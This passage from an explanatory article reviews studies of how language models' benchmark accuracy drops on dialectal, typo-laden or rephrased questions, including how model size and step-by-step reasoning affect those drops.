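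In *Brittlebench*, personas lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 1 point, GPT-5's by about 4 and Llama 3.1 8B's by nearly 15. The personas don't look like an answer to the question, unlike Jia and Liang's sentence about Jeff Dean.

### Dialect

The best current test using text written by dialect speakers is in Vietnamese. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had native speakers or long-term residents of six regions rewrite 400 items in their own dialects. Two reviewers checked each of the 2,400 rewrites. The items covered emotions in social media posts, inference, multiple-choice reading questions and questions whose answer is a phrase from a passage.

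Ten models lost an average of 2.8 points on Vietnamese dialects. Results varied widely by region. The models gained 0.4 points on northern dialect, which is close to the written standard, and lost 6.2 on the dialect of the area around Huế in central Vietnam. They lost 9.8 points on that dialect when answering questions about a passage, where only the question was in dialect. Central dialects have different question words, such as "mô" for the standard "đâu" ("where").

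The reviewers judged that 72.1% of the rewrites fully kept the meaning, 21.4% partly kept it and 6.5% did not, so invalid items could account for some of the losses. But on the passage questions, GPT-4o scored 83.2 in standard Vietnamese and between 81.6 and 86.2 in the four central dialects, so most of the rewritten questions must still have been answerable. Invalid items therefore probably don't explain why Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, fell from 38.9 to 17.1 on the Huế-area versions.

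However, these models are old, and all but GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, have at most 9 billion parameters. The researchers also picked items with many words that vary by region, so everyday text would probably cause smaller losses.

The evidence on newer models comes from artificial dialect. Chen, Dutt and colleagues used a program that applies the recorded grammatical features of four varieties of English as densely as possible, which they describe as a deliberate worst case. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 2.6 to 3.9 points on questions about emails. In conversations involving tool use, it lost 14.7 points with Indian English and none with Black South African English. Neither study shows how well a model from 2026 understands text written by dialect speakers.

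### Several changes at once

Real messages often depart from standard text in several ways at once. *Brittlebench* tested pairs of edits on MMLU with one model, Qwen3 8B. Some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45 points, far more than either edit alone, and the order of the edits affected the result. By contrast, learner English and typos together reduced performance on maths problems by about the sum of their separate effects.

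*Brittlebench* builds its pairs from edits that are already extreme, and it checked validity only for single edits. A typo followed by a split can make a word unrecognisable. People would need to read the combined versions before anyone could attribute the whole 45 points to the model.

### Whether larger models are more stable

Larger models often lose fewer points. In the French test, Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 1.8, 1.3 and 0.7 points, and the Gemma 3 models showed the same trend. With the heavy typos in *Brittlebench*, Qwen3 4B lost 9.3 points and Qwen3 32B lost 7.5. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* also reports that larger models are less sensitive than smaller ones in the same family.

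Kostić and colleagues concluded that larger models aren't reliably more robust. On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy when words were replaced with synonyms (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84). On SQuAD and the clinical questions, larger models lost less (−0.47 and −0.67). Much of the MMLU result may arise because larger models start further above the 25% accuracy that guessing gives, so they have more to lose.

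| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Points lost to synonyms | Loss as a share of accuracy above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |

By this measure, model size made almost no difference to the losses, whether they came from the models or from spoiled questions. The results also give little support to the claim that larger models are more fragile. *LANTERN* found no clear link between size and robustness to typos either. One of its examples is Gemma 2 2B, which scored higher on the difficult MMLU-Pro with typos than without, but a model that small may have had little accuracy to lose.

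Larger models can become less sure of their answers even where they keep more of them. In the French test, Yu and colleagues also measured the error in the probabilities models gave to the options. This error grew more for Qwen3 32B than for Qwen3 14B, although the larger model lost less accuracy.

Newer and stronger models still do worse on changed text. In the email tests, GPT-5.6 Terra had the best scores on the original requests and the largest number of statistically significant drops, though its higher scores also left more room for drops. With indirect wording, it lost 43% of its successes in conversations with tools, compared with 53% for the weaker GPT-5.4-mini and 36% for Kimi-K2.6.

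### Whether reasoning removes the problem

A model that works through a question step by step could notice a typo and correct it before answering. *Brittlebench* tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, using typos, dropped function words and extra spaces.

| | Original questions (%) | Edited questions (%) | Loss (points) | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 | 35% |
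| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 | 34% |

Reasoning made the loss smaller by 0.41 points. It also left Claude with fewer errors on the original questions, and the edits raised the number of errors by about a third in both cases. Reasoning thus improved Claude's answers in general but gave almost no special protection against the edits. (The accuracies are higher than in the main test partly because the researchers left out questions where they couldn't extract an answer.)

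Reasoning seemed to make GPT-5.4 more sensitive to typos. Zhu and colleagues found that neighbouring-key typos lowered its score by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high and by 9.3 points without reasoning, although it scored equally well on the original questions in both settings. They tested this model on only 100 questions per benchmark, so chance may explain part of the gap. Typos that changed numbers in the questions may also explain part of it, since a model that reasons carefully will solve the changed problem and be marked wrong.
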